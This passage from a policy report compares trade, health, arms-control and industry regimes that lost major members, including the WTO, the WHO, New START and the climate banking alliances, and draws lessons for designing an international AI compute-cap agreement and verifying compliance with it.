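In 2020 the European Union, China and more than a dozen other members set up an interim arrangement that replaces appeals with arbitration, which WTO rules already allowed. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each case. Arbitrators issued the first award in December 2022, in a dispute about Colombian duties on frozen fries. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. The participants then accounted for more than half of world trade, although India and the United States hadn't joined.

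Governments could easily replace judges, but not a losing government's consent to be judged. The arrangement therefore works among its members but does not bind the largest country outside it. The case also suggests that a leader with a veto can do more harm by staying than by leaving. If the United States had left the WTO, the others could have promptly appointed new judges. An AI safety body that requires unanimous decisions would have the same weakness.

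The Trans-Pacific Partnership is the clearest success. Twelve countries signed this trade agreement in 2016, and Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, before it took effect. The original agreement could not take effect without the United States, because the countries ratifying it had to produce 85 per cent of the group's combined output and the United States produced about 60 per cent. Led by Japan, the other eleven countries rewrote this rule and signed a new version in March 2018, which took effect that December.

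The remaining members of the Trans-Pacific Partnership left most of the text alone but suspended 22 provisions, many of which the Americans had wanted, such as longer protection for some medicines. This fits the theory of a coercive leader, since the members had accepted many of these rules only in return for access to the American market. Suspending the provisions also made them easy to restore if the United States came back.

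Countries that stayed in the Pacific agreement gained a trade advantage over outsiders. Japan cut its duty on beef from members such as Canada and New Zealand, while American ranchers still paid 38.5 per cent. But the United States soon recovered part of the benefit without rejoining. In 2019 it negotiated a separate deal with Japan that removed much of its farmers' disadvantage. Britain joined the agreement in 2024. Even so, without the American market, which was the main attraction for several founders, the group is much smaller than they planned.

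### The World Health Organization since 2025

The WHO sets health standards, advises governments and coordinates the response to epidemics. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026) puts annual American payments over the past decade at 163 million to 816 million dollars. In 2022 and 2023 they made up 15.6 per cent of the WHO's revenue. The United States also supplied laboratory work and experts, some of whom worked at WHO offices.

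Trump began to withdraw the United States from the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2020, but Biden reversed the decision before it took effect. Trump ordered withdrawal again in January 2025, stopped US funding and recalled US staff. His administration declared the exit complete a year later, though the WHO questions whether a member can finish leaving while it still owes fees. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave too.

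The remaining members responded mostly by making the WHO smaller. They cut the planned core budget for 2026 and 2027 from 5.3 to 4.2 billion dollars and raised their own membership fees by 20 per cent (WHO 2025). The fee increase was part of a plan from 2022, so it wasn't simply a reaction to the exit. It also didn't fully replace the fees of the United States, which had owed 22 per cent of the total. A WHO paper sets out a "78% model", which leaves that share out instead of dividing it among the other members. If total fees were 100 before, the others paid 78, and a 20 per cent increase brings that to 93.6.

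Voluntary money replaced only a little of the rest. New pledges in May 2025 came to about $170 million, against a shortfall of $1.5 billion (Health Policy Watch, *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget*). Switzerland promised $40 million, Sweden $13.5 million and Angola $8 million (BusinessWorld). The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity, promised up to $58 million by 2028 (Fierce Pharma, *After WHO loses its top donor in US*).

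China is now the largest payer of WHO membership fees. Its bill rose from about 88 million dollars in 2025 to 138 million in 2026, partly because the United Nations had recalculated each country's share. China argued against the general increase in fees (Health Policy Watch, *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*). It also pledged 500 million dollars over five years, but BusinessWorld quotes its diplomats as saying that this includes mandatory fees. Five years of fees at the 2026 rate would come to 690 million, so the pledge may contain no new money. Germany is not stepping in either. Its draft budget for 2027 cuts global health funding, although members of parliament oppose the cuts (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back*).

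The WHO had lost 2,507 staff by March 2026 through job cuts and other departures. In May its core budget was still 420 million dollars short, and its emergency operations lacked a further 553 million. Its fund for the first days of an outbreak held less than 20 million dollars, against a target of 100 million. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports all of these figures. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told its board in February that things would be far worse without the higher membership fees (UN News, 2026).

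The WHO now faces the kind of crisis that Kindleberger thought would test a regime without its leader. International Health Policies reports that by November 2026 an Ebola emergency had lasted more than six months, and cases had more than doubled in three months. The WHO was still running the international response. But outbreaks also grew when the United States was a member, as in West Africa in 2014, so we can't tell from the rise in cases how much the US absence matters.

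Some of the record contradicts the more pessimistic predictions. In May 2025, four months after the United States announced it would leave the World Health Organization, 124 countries approved a new agreement on preparing for pandemics. Keohane had expected members to find it harder to create new regimes than to keep old ones after a leader's decline. But the United States had taken part in most of the negotiations, which began in 2021, so the remaining members were finishing an agreement it had helped to develop. In 2026 they were still arguing over a key annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens.

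### What separates the outcomes

| Regime | Does the body exist? | Do members comply? | Does it still have an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | Closed in 1946 | Almost fully with the 1935 sanctions | Not on war; yes on technical work |
| Fixed exchange rates | The IMF does | No, fixed rates ended in 1973 | Through lending only |
| Coffee quotas | The organization does | No, quotas ended in 1989 | Not on prices |
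| Kyoto Protocol | In law, but with no targets after 2020 | Those that kept targets met them | Small |
| Paris Agreement | Yes | Partly; members choose their own targets | Probably some |
| WTO appeals | The WTO does; its Appellate Body has no judges | Yes, within the interim arrangement | Partial |
| Pacific trade agreement | Yes, with one new member | Largely | Yes, on a smaller scale |
| WHO | Yes | About 70 per cent of fees collected | Reduced, by an unknown amount |

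The regimes did best where others could replace what the leader had supplied. Foundations could pay for the League's epidemic reports, and WTO members could find other arbitrators. Nobody could replace American gold, or the American customs officers who turned away coffee above the quota. The WHO falls in between, because other countries could afford to replace the leader's money but mostly chose not to.

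That choice is the second difference. Japan wanted the Pacific agreement enough to lead it, and the European Union made substantial concessions for Kyoto. Britain and France had other priorities in 1935, as did Brazil in 1989. The WHO may have a potential k-group, since a few rich countries could cover the American share with a small part of their budgets, but each has reasons to wait for the others to pay.

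Benefits that only members receive also helped regimes survive. Lower tariffs rewarded the Pacific countries for staying, whereas a coffee producer that kept to its quota while others cheated sold less coffee. An AI safety regime could offer its members exclusive benefits, such as shared warnings about attacks or easier access to a large market. Without them, companies that held back would lose business, as the coffee producer did.

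The expectation that the leader will return probably helped to hold the Paris Agreement together after 2017, when other governments could hope that the next president would rejoin. But it also gives members a reason not to replace the leader's contributions. Leaving the American share of WHO fees vacant makes much more sense if the United States may be back in 2029 than if it won't be. After two exits from the same agreement, other governments have less reason to trust a promise to return, since they know that the following president could leave again.

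These differences are hard to separate with so few cases. The Pacific agreement had nearly every advantage and the coffee agreement had almost none, so neither case shows which advantage mattered most. The type of regime may explain as much as any of these differences, since the three arrangements that lost most of their force (collective security, fixed exchange rates and coffee quotas) all depended on restraint.

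### Did the survivors keep only their form?

A sceptic could read the same record as evidence that these regimes survive only in name, and that members stay because leaving would be embarrassing and staying requires little of them. Chatham House argues in an essay on AI governance that American withdrawals from climate accords, the WHO and other bodies have undermined international institutions.

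Kyoto fits this reading well. Its members complied fully with their targets, which required little effort from many of them, while the countries that would have had to make larger cuts left or refused to continue. The Coffee Organization also fits, since it lost the quotas that were its main purpose but kept its office. Gray's study of economic organizations calls such institutions zombies.

The Paris Agreement is a less clear case. World emissions reached a record in 2024, but forecasts of warming under current policies have fallen from 3–3.5°C in 2015 to about 2.8°C. Cheaper solar panels and batteries explain part of this fall, and nobody knows how much the agreement contributed. The agreement was also weak from the start, because negotiators made its targets voluntary, partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. It did not become more ambitious when the United States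 left.

After its leader leaves, an organization can also change its purpose to suit whoever now funds it. The League became something like a research institute, which was useful but not what Wilson had wanted. The WHO may also be changing to suit its donors. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* reports concern that the Gates Foundation's preference for vaccines leaves other health problems in a "pocket of poverty" within the budget. A safety laboratory that replaced its leading developer's money with a grant from a charity or a smaller company could end up testing what the new donor cares about.

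The Pacific agreement is the best evidence against the sceptic's view. Its members actually cut tariffs, American farmers noticed the difference, and other countries asked to join. The WTO's interim arrangement also changes what governments do, because its members have given up the option of filing an appeal that nobody can hear. However, both agreements bind only the countries that chose to join, and members can benefit without the United States holding back. A limit on AI capabilities would depend on US restraint.

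## Arms-limitation treaties and the AI agreements modelled on them

Arms-limitation treaties commit states to restraint, so they resemble a limit on AI capability more closely than trade or health agreements do. Most of these treaties had no hegemon and bound a few powers of comparable strength, much like the leading AI developers. Any of the strongest parties could seriously damage the treaty by leaving.

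### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. The treaty text held by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924) caps new battleships at 35,000 tons and forbids starting to build any for ten years, with some exceptions. Its schedules would eventually leave the United States and the British Empire with 15 large warships each and Japan with nine.

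The Washington Naval Treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and a government that wanted to end it had to give two years' notice but no reason. One notice ended the treaty for all five powers, so none would be bound by the limits while another built freely. The treaty's replacement rules allowed three years between starting a battleship and finishing it, so the notice period covered about two thirds of the time needed to build one.

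On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. (Finke places the notice at the end of a 24-year period, but it came less than 13 years after the signing.) Japan's ambassador in Washington explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to abolish the fixed ratios between navies. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, and all had refused. The American secretary of state, Hull (1934), answered in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that countries with different defensive needs could be equally secure without equal navies. An AI limit that froze the present ranking could cause a similar grievance in the country it kept in second place.

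Japan promised that it had no intention of expanding its navy. But according to a list of documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian, it walked out of the London naval conference of 1935, refused to limit the calibre of battleship guns and rejected an exchange of building information. In March 1936, the United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty that dropped the limits on numbers but kept the 35,000-ton ceiling. An "escalator clause" let members build bigger ships if an outsider did.

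By early 1938, Time reported, Britain, France and the United States had heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships and had asked it whether this was true. Japan declined to reveal its plans, and France said it couldn't establish with certainty what Japan was building. The United States wanted to use the escalator clause anyway, though it admitted in a telegram that it had "no completely convincing evidence" (Office of the Historian, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, 1938). On 30 June 1938 the three governments signed a protocol that allowed larger ships. Japan had started building a battleship of more than 60,000 tons in November 1937.

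The members that trusted each other maintained some restraint for eighteen months after the original treaty ended. That restraint gave way because they had a well-founded suspicion about what Japan was building, though none of them could prove it. The notice period had worked as intended, but it didn't oblige Japan to report what it built afterwards.

### The United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

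In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict defences against long-range missiles. If neither country could block a retaliatory strike, neither had much reason to attack first or to build extra missiles to get through the other's defences. Finke considers this treaty similar to a limit on AI because it also covered technology that nobody had built yet.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests in jeopardy. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. He said it hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue" states, none of which were parties to it. A leading member may therefore leave a restraint regime because of outside threats, even if the other members have complied.

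Russia called the decision a mistake but did not rush to build missile defences of its own. The day after the treaty ended, it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement on offensive missiles that had never taken effect. Yet three weeks earlier the two presidents had signed a new treaty to reduce their countries' deployed warheads. Limits on offensive weapons thus lasted for more than two decades after the limits on defensive ones ended.

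The United States also kept its missile defences limited for a while after leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because interceptors were expensive and often missed in tests. Fifteen years after the exit it had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at a single site, though it used them to protect the whole country, which the treaty had forbidden. This restraint resembles the Korean War limits that Jervis declined to call a regime.

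The larger effects took longer to appear. In 2018 President Putin presented new weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* argues that a space-based shield, the most ambitious part of the American Golden Dome plan, is incompatible with the mutual vulnerability that the treaty had protected. Russia had years to adjust because missile-defence technology was immature, but a leading AI developer that left a capability limit could start a larger training run the next day.

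### New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Either country could withdraw with three months' notice, but neither did.

In early 2023 Putin announced, without giving the United States useful warning, that Russia was suspending its participation in New START and would resume only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then did the same. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty's limits in the years that followed, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. The American government reached that judgement using satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors.

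New START expired on 5 February 2026, a date set in 2021 when the two sides used their only extension. Liang (2026) recounts in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Putin proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to the main limits for another year, and that Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did. Like Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down, this promise depends on being able to check what the other side is doing.

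Either side could exceed the old limits fairly quickly. FAS estimates that the United States could load bombers with nuclear weapons from storage within days or weeks, while adding 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. In mid-2026, the Stockholm research institute SIPRI described how both might expand their arsenals, partly in response to China, which has around 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country.

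In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no timetable for the dialogue and no plan for arms-control talks. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

New START is the most encouraging of these cases for restraint without a working regime, but its lesson may not apply to AI. A country that can already destroy its opponent gains little from another hundred warheads, so it can wait to see what the other side does. A more capable AI model, however, attracts customers at once and may help its developer build the next one.

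### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, has survived the exit of a weak member. Article X lets a state leave on three months' notice (Finke says six) if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

In March 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended it a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal, and the UN imposed sanctions after North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, but neither response reversed the withdrawal.

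Finke reports that no other state had used the clause by July 2026. South Korea and Japan, the neighbours with the most to fear, did not build nuclear weapons in response, probably in large part because the United States had promised to defend them. The regime's strongest member was still there and was paying for their protection. The case is therefore good evidence that a restraint regime can survive the loss of a small party while its leader stays. It is much weaker evidence that a regime could survive the leader's own exit, which would remove that protection.

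### Finke's terms for leaving an AI agreement

In a July 2026 paper, Finke asks how states should be able to loosen or leave an agreement that caps the computing power used to train an AI model. He assumes that China and all members of NATO sign, while some countries outside the agreement can still develop advanced AI, though much less well. In his scenario, the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The United States leads China by about seven months. No signatory can switch off another's computers, so the main reason to comply is reputation.

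He judges possible conditions for loosening the cap by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to game it.
2. Sovereignty: a state can still leave if its assessment of AI changes.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition holds.
4. Precedent: similar terms have worked in earlier treaties.

No single condition does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedent, but the danger may be no smaller when the date arrives. A test based on progress in safety research and in society's readiness would be more accurate, but it is harder to judge, and governments have little experience with it.

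Finke therefore recommends a term of five years, during which a new organization works out when it would be safe to raise the cap. If the parties can't agree on its conditions by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state may also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

New START's expiry suggests a weakness in this plan. A leading power that wanted to be free of the cap could reject every proposed condition until the five years were up and then refuse the extension, all without withdrawing or breaking any rule.

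Finke includes a withdrawal clause because some countries would be outside the agreement. Otherwise Finke would leave it out, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty let any single power end it, for any reason. Its unusual feature was that everyone's obligations ended on the same day, and an AI agreement could copy this whether or not outsiders were a threat.

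Finke bases his four-month notice period on the time it takes to build a data centre. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre to house them. The signatories must be free to exceed the limit before that country catches up. The fastest planned construction of a very large data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed one took about four, and he uses the shorter time. His notice period is at the 28th percentile of those in the agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

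This reasoning gives the longest notice period a threatened signatory could safely accept, and only if it spots the construction on the first day. If it takes a month to notice, it remains bound for a month after the outsider is ready. The members that stay in the agreement want a longer notice period, so that they have more time to prepare for an unrestrained leader. If that leader is seven months ahead, four months isn't long enough for a follower to catch up at the usual pace.

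### Progress without new buildings

Finke's calculation treats hardware as the bottleneck, but better algorithms can make a model more capable on the chips a country already has, without any visible construction. Suppose an outsider has half the permitted computing power. To match the signatories with hardware, it must double its chips and house them, which takes at least four months on Finke's figures. If it privately discovers a training method that is twice as efficient, it catches up as soon as it has trained a model. The signatories may learn of this only when the model appears, so no notice period based on construction time would protect them.

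A signatory that plans to leave could exploit the same gap. It could test new methods in small training runs that the cap allows, comply fully for the four months before it leaves, and then apply everything it had learned in one large run. The other signatories would have had the same time to prepare but wouldn't know the methods.

Progress that everybody shares leaves the ranking unchanged but weakens the cap each year. If efficiency triples annually, then after five years a training run at the same cap achieves as much as a run with 243 times the computing power would have achieved at the start. If efficiency grows sixfold annually, the multiple is 7,776. Both rates are hypothetical, but even at the slower one, the parties would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year to keep capability constant. Finke recognises that a computing cap would not stop progress, but the changes he describes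 all raise the cap. The naval powers scheduled a conference after eight years to review technical developments, which would be far too long to wait under an AI agreement.

So four months is defensible as an answer to the threat of new data centres, but probably too long for a signatory facing an outsider with a secret breakthrough. Shortening it would take away what little warning the followers get. Capping tested capabilities instead of computing power would avoid part of this trade-off. Finke mentions this option but notes that nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that withstands attempts to game them.

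### Making exit visible or costly

A party has less reason to leave an agreement if others would notice immediately or if it couldn't use the freedom it gained by leaving. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how the United States and China might check each other's compliance. They focus on chips because only a few companies make the advanced ones and a hidden data centre may be hard to find. Inspectors would first locate the chips and then determine what they are being used for.

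| Method | How it works | What it needs | Readiness in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Access to data centres | Usable at once |
| Chips that report their location | Servers around the world time each chip's replies | A secret key that nobody can extract from the chip | Needed stronger protection against tampering |
| Re-running declared work | A verifier repeats part of what an operator says its chips did | A data centre that both sides trust with their secrets | Not built |
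| Limits on connections | Small groups of chips can answer users but can't exchange enough data to join a large training run | Physical access and monitoring | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Enforcing processors | A secure processor beside each chip records its activity or restricts which other chips it can work with | A casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it | Not built; one version seemed possible in under two years |

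Scher and Thiergart concluded that verification was feasible even at short notice, given enough political will, because inspectors with wide access could often make up for missing technology, though most of the methods still required years of research. They also expected a cheating state to spread its training over many small sites, so inspectors might have to watch sites with only a few thousand chips. More efficient algorithms make this problem worse because they let a state do more with each hidden chip.

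Inspections mainly help against secret exit. A state that leaves openly can send the inspectors home and stop sharing information, as Japan did with its shipbuilding plans and Russia with its missile data. Satellite photographs can still show how many missile silos it has, but not whether the chips in a data centre are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart think that even measuring the chips' electricity use would probably not be enough to tell these uses apart if the operator was trying to deceive.

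Processors that enforce an agreement could keep doing so after the inspectors had left. Finke describes a system in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt another's development by withholding its key. A state that left would then lose the use of its best chips, so it would gain little over the remaining members. But in July 2026 Finke still treated this system as something to hope for, and he designed his exit terms assuming it wouldn't exist.

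Sharing the keys raises political problems too. If five states each hold one and the chips need all five, any single state can shut down everybody's AI, much as one WTO member could disable the Appellate Body. If three keys are enough, a leader that leaves with two allies can carry on as before. Chips made before the agreement would have to be found and refitted, or the departing state would use those instead. The leading state would also have to accept the arrangement while it was still ahead, knowing that it was giving its rivals the power to shut down its AI. It might agree if it expected to lose its lead soon.

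## Industry agreements that lost their largest members

If AI developers agreed among themselves to slow down, their agreement would resemble the voluntary codes and alliances of other industries more than New START. A company can leave such an arrangement with a one-line statement. It also answers to governments, which may want it to stay or leave.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme. Its members promised to cut the emissions linked to their loans and investments to net zero by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members with more than 40 per cent of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). It was mostly a restraint regime, because keeping the promise eventually means refusing some profitable loans to oil and coal companies, which can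 then borrow from a rival bank. But it also published guidance on setting targets, which is a form of provision.

Goldman Sachs was the first big American bank to leave the alliance, in early December 2024, and Wells Fargo left about two weeks later, according to American Banker's *JPMorgan becomes the last big U.S. bank to quit climate-banking group*. Citigroup and Bank of America followed at the end of the month, and Morgan Stanley left on 2 January 2025. JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the country, was the last of the six to leave, on 7 January. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Leaves Net Zero Banking Group, Completing Departure of Major U.S. Banks* reports that only three American banks, none of them large, were then on the alliance's list.

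About 140 institutions still belonged that January, according to EnergyTech's *Yank Retreat* (2025), so a count of members would not have shown the damage. But the departures spread to Canada, as ESG Dive (2025) reports, and then to Japan and Europe, with HSBC leaving in July.

In April 2025 the alliance gave its members more flexibility over their climate targets (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025) and stopped requiring them to aim for no more than 1.5°C of warming. Members kept leaving. On 27 August the steering group asked the remaining banks to vote on replacing the alliance with published guidance, according to UNEP FI (2025), the UN body that hosted the alliance. The banks agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October. Any bank can still use the guidance, so the help the alliance provided outlasted the limits it placed on its members, much as the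 IMF's lending outlasted fixed exchange rates.

Looser targets probably didn't help because the main problem was membership itself. Some American lawmakers alleged that it broke antitrust rules, which limit what competitors may agree among themselves (Profit's *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025)), and a milder joint target does little for a bank accused of acting jointly with its competitors. The House Judiciary Committee criticised financial climate alliances in December 2024, according to The Wealth Advisor's *JPMorgan Completes Wall Street's Retreat From Key Cimate Alliance*. Donald Trump had won the presidential election a month earlier, and all six banks left before he took office. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Banks and Asset Managers Abandon the Goal of Net Zero* (2025) calls the departures "anticipatory obedience".

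Foreign banks with business in the United States faced some of the same pressure and might have left anyway, so we can't tell how much harm the American exits did by themselves. But the speed of the exits suggests that the banks were also watching each other, since each departure made the remaining American members more conspicuous. The related group for asset managers suspended its activities on 13 January 2025, within days of losing BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. The NYU center thinks it may have done so to prevent a run of exits like the one at the banking alliance.

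### The insurers leave sooner

The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, a sister alliance, had already collapsed in 2023, when Joe Biden was president. It had no American members, according to Family Wealth Report's *Insurers Continue Quitting Net Zero Pact* (2023). Eight companies had founded it in 2021, and by early 2023 it had nearly 30 members with about 15 per cent of the world's premiums (ESG Today's *Insurers Exit Net Zero Insurance Alliance as U.S. Political Pressure Builds*).

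Munich Re was the first to leave the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, on 31 March 2023, and Zurich and Hannover Re followed. On 15 May a group of state attorneys general wrote to the members, questioning whether the collaboration was legal and blaming it for higher insurance costs and petrol prices (Kentucky Attorney General, 2023). Swiss Re left about a week later. AXA, which had chaired the alliance, left on 25 May along with SCOR and Allianz, bringing the number of prominent departures to seven (Marsh, 2023, *ESG-Bashing Triggers More Defections From Insurer Climate Group*). By 2 June Insurance Journal (2023) counted 15 departures, about half the membership in nine weeks.

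The Utah Attorney General (2023) presented Swiss Re's exit as a consequence of the letter, but Swiss Re gave no reason, and three large members had left before the letter went out. Many of the departing companies did earn much of their premium income in the United States, as S&P Global Market Intelligence points out, and each state there regulates insurance separately, so state officials had a way to threaten them. But *US regulation fears drive insurers' climate alliance breakup* reports that companies with tiny American businesses also left in the last week of May. Those companies were more likely following the others than responding to the states.

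AXA's exit is the closest of these cases to a leader's exit, and more than half of the recorded departures came on the day it left or in the next eight days. But AXA chaired the alliance without dominating it, and four big insurers had already left. Its departure seems to have sped up a collapse that was under way.

Munich Re was the only one of the fifteen to explain itself publicly. It cited "material antitrust risks" because the members represented so much of the insurance market. But it stayed in a similar alliance of asset owners, because that group's members held a smaller share of their market and it considered the legal risk low. Its climate goals were the same in both cases, so the members' combined size was the main reason it treated the two alliances differently. AI developers face antitrust risk too, and a restraint regime among them would have to include nearly every company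 at the frontier to work, which would make that risk as high as possible.

The alliance had tried to protect its members by having each commit "unilaterally and independently", in the words of the *Public statement by the United Nations Environment Programme*. No court ruled on whether this was enough, and the two federal antitrust agencies didn't answer when S&P asked them about the states' claims. The insurers left anyway, and in April 2024 the UN closed the alliance and replaced it with a discussion forum that requires no targets.

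### Twitter and the disinformation code

The threat of legal action drove companies out of the climate alliances, whereas the law encouraged companies to take part in the European Union's code of practice on disinformation. The code is voluntary, and in 2023 it had 38 signatories, including Google, Meta, TikTok and several fact-checking organisations, according to Quartz's *Twitter has withdrawn from an EU deal to combat disinformation*. Twitter had signed before Elon Musk bought it in late 2022.

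Twitter stopped complying with the EU's disinformation code before it left. In February 2023 it was the only major platform that hadn't sent the EU a complete report, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023). UTS's *Nowhere to hide/ Twitter 2.0* notes that Twitter's report contained none of the figures requested under the code. Twitter had said nothing about leaving when the EU commissioner Thierry Breton announced its withdrawal on 26 May.

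After Twitter left, the other large platforms stayed and kept reporting. Twitter was smaller than Google or Meta and had never led the group, so its departure is weak evidence about a leader's exit. In early 2025, when the EU was about to give the code formal status under the Digital Services Act, several large platforms dropped some of their commitments, and Google declined to add fact-checks to its search results. American politics had changed by then, and Meta was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States, so Twitter's example was at most one influence among several.

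The Digital Services Act applied to Twitter whether or not it had signed the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. From 25 August 2023, the act required platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to deal with harmful content and submit yearly risk assessments. Twitter therefore had only three months between leaving the code and facing binding duties, which gave the remaining platforms less reason to leave too.

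But the act didn't turn every promise in the code into a legal duty, and enforcement was slow. The European Commission opened an investigation of the company, by then called X, in December 2023 and fined it 120 million euros two years later. The fine was for misleading verification badges, a poor public archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers who wanted data. It didn't cover the spread of disinformation, which the code was meant to reduce. An AI developer that left a safety regime could release several generations of models in the two and a half years that passed between the company's exit and the fine.

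### Nuclear operators as each other's hostages

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, has never lost a major member. American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company that operates or builds commercial reactors in the United States has belonged continuously since then. INPO's history helps explain why members stay, but not how such a body survives an exit.

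INPO's main work is peer inspection. Its teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, and in 2006 the industry lent it more than 600 people for short assignments. A team compares a plant with standards that are often stricter than the law, then gives the company a written report and a numerical score. The results stay private, so managers can speak fairly openly about their problems. If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive contacts the company's chief executive and, if necessary, its board. The last step is to suspend the company's membership. INPO had never needed to do this by 2007, but its report says that suspension would limit a company's ability to get insurance.

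The insurance link works in two ways. The operators' mutual insurer reads INPO's reports and looks for anything that could make a plant uninsurable. American law also makes the operators share the cost of a very large accident at any one plant, because under the Price-Anderson system they may all have to pay an extra premium. The nuclear regulator, the NRC, reviews this burden in its reports to Congress. Devanney, in *Why is INPO far more effective*, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and argues that the operators created INPO once they realised they were insuring each other. He is a harsh critic of the NRC, so his comparison of the two bodies isn't neutral, but he and INPO agree that a plant outside INPO would struggle to get insurance.

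The NRC also backs INPO with powers that INPO lacks, since it can fine an operator or close a plant. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a model for the oil industry and concluded that such a body can supplement government oversight but can't replace it.

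Public opinion gave the operators another reason to care about each other's safety. The reaction to Three Mile Island stopped the American industry from expanding for three decades, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* quotes INPO's founding chairman: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." AI developers would have a similar reason to inspect each other if they expected an accident at one company to bring restrictions on all of them.

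INPO's figures show large improvements. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median was above 91 per cent, and most plants went a year without an automatic shutdown. Workers' collective radiation dose had fallen to about a seventh of its earlier level. But over the same years the NRC was active and operators were gaining experience. Since every operator had joined INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members.

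King and Lenox add that there were few nuclear operators and that regulation limited competition between them. A utility with its own service area lost no customers when it told another how to prevent a pump failure. INPO reports that the sharing continued after many states opened their electricity markets to competition. This is mildly encouraging, although competitors can copy much less from a company that sells electricity than from one that builds AI models.

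### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried something similar with much weaker enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the industry's trade association started Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own goals and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the programme, the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply.

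The study tracked 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of similarly sized plants in the same branch of the industry. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned roughly a third of the plants.

Compared with similar plants, members cleaned up slightly more slowly than non-members, by around 6 per cent of a standard deviation a year. After 1990, companies' annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by almost half, but members didn't lead the reduction. King and Lenox suspect that membership worked as a "smoke screen", because outsiders couldn't tell the careful members from the careless ones.

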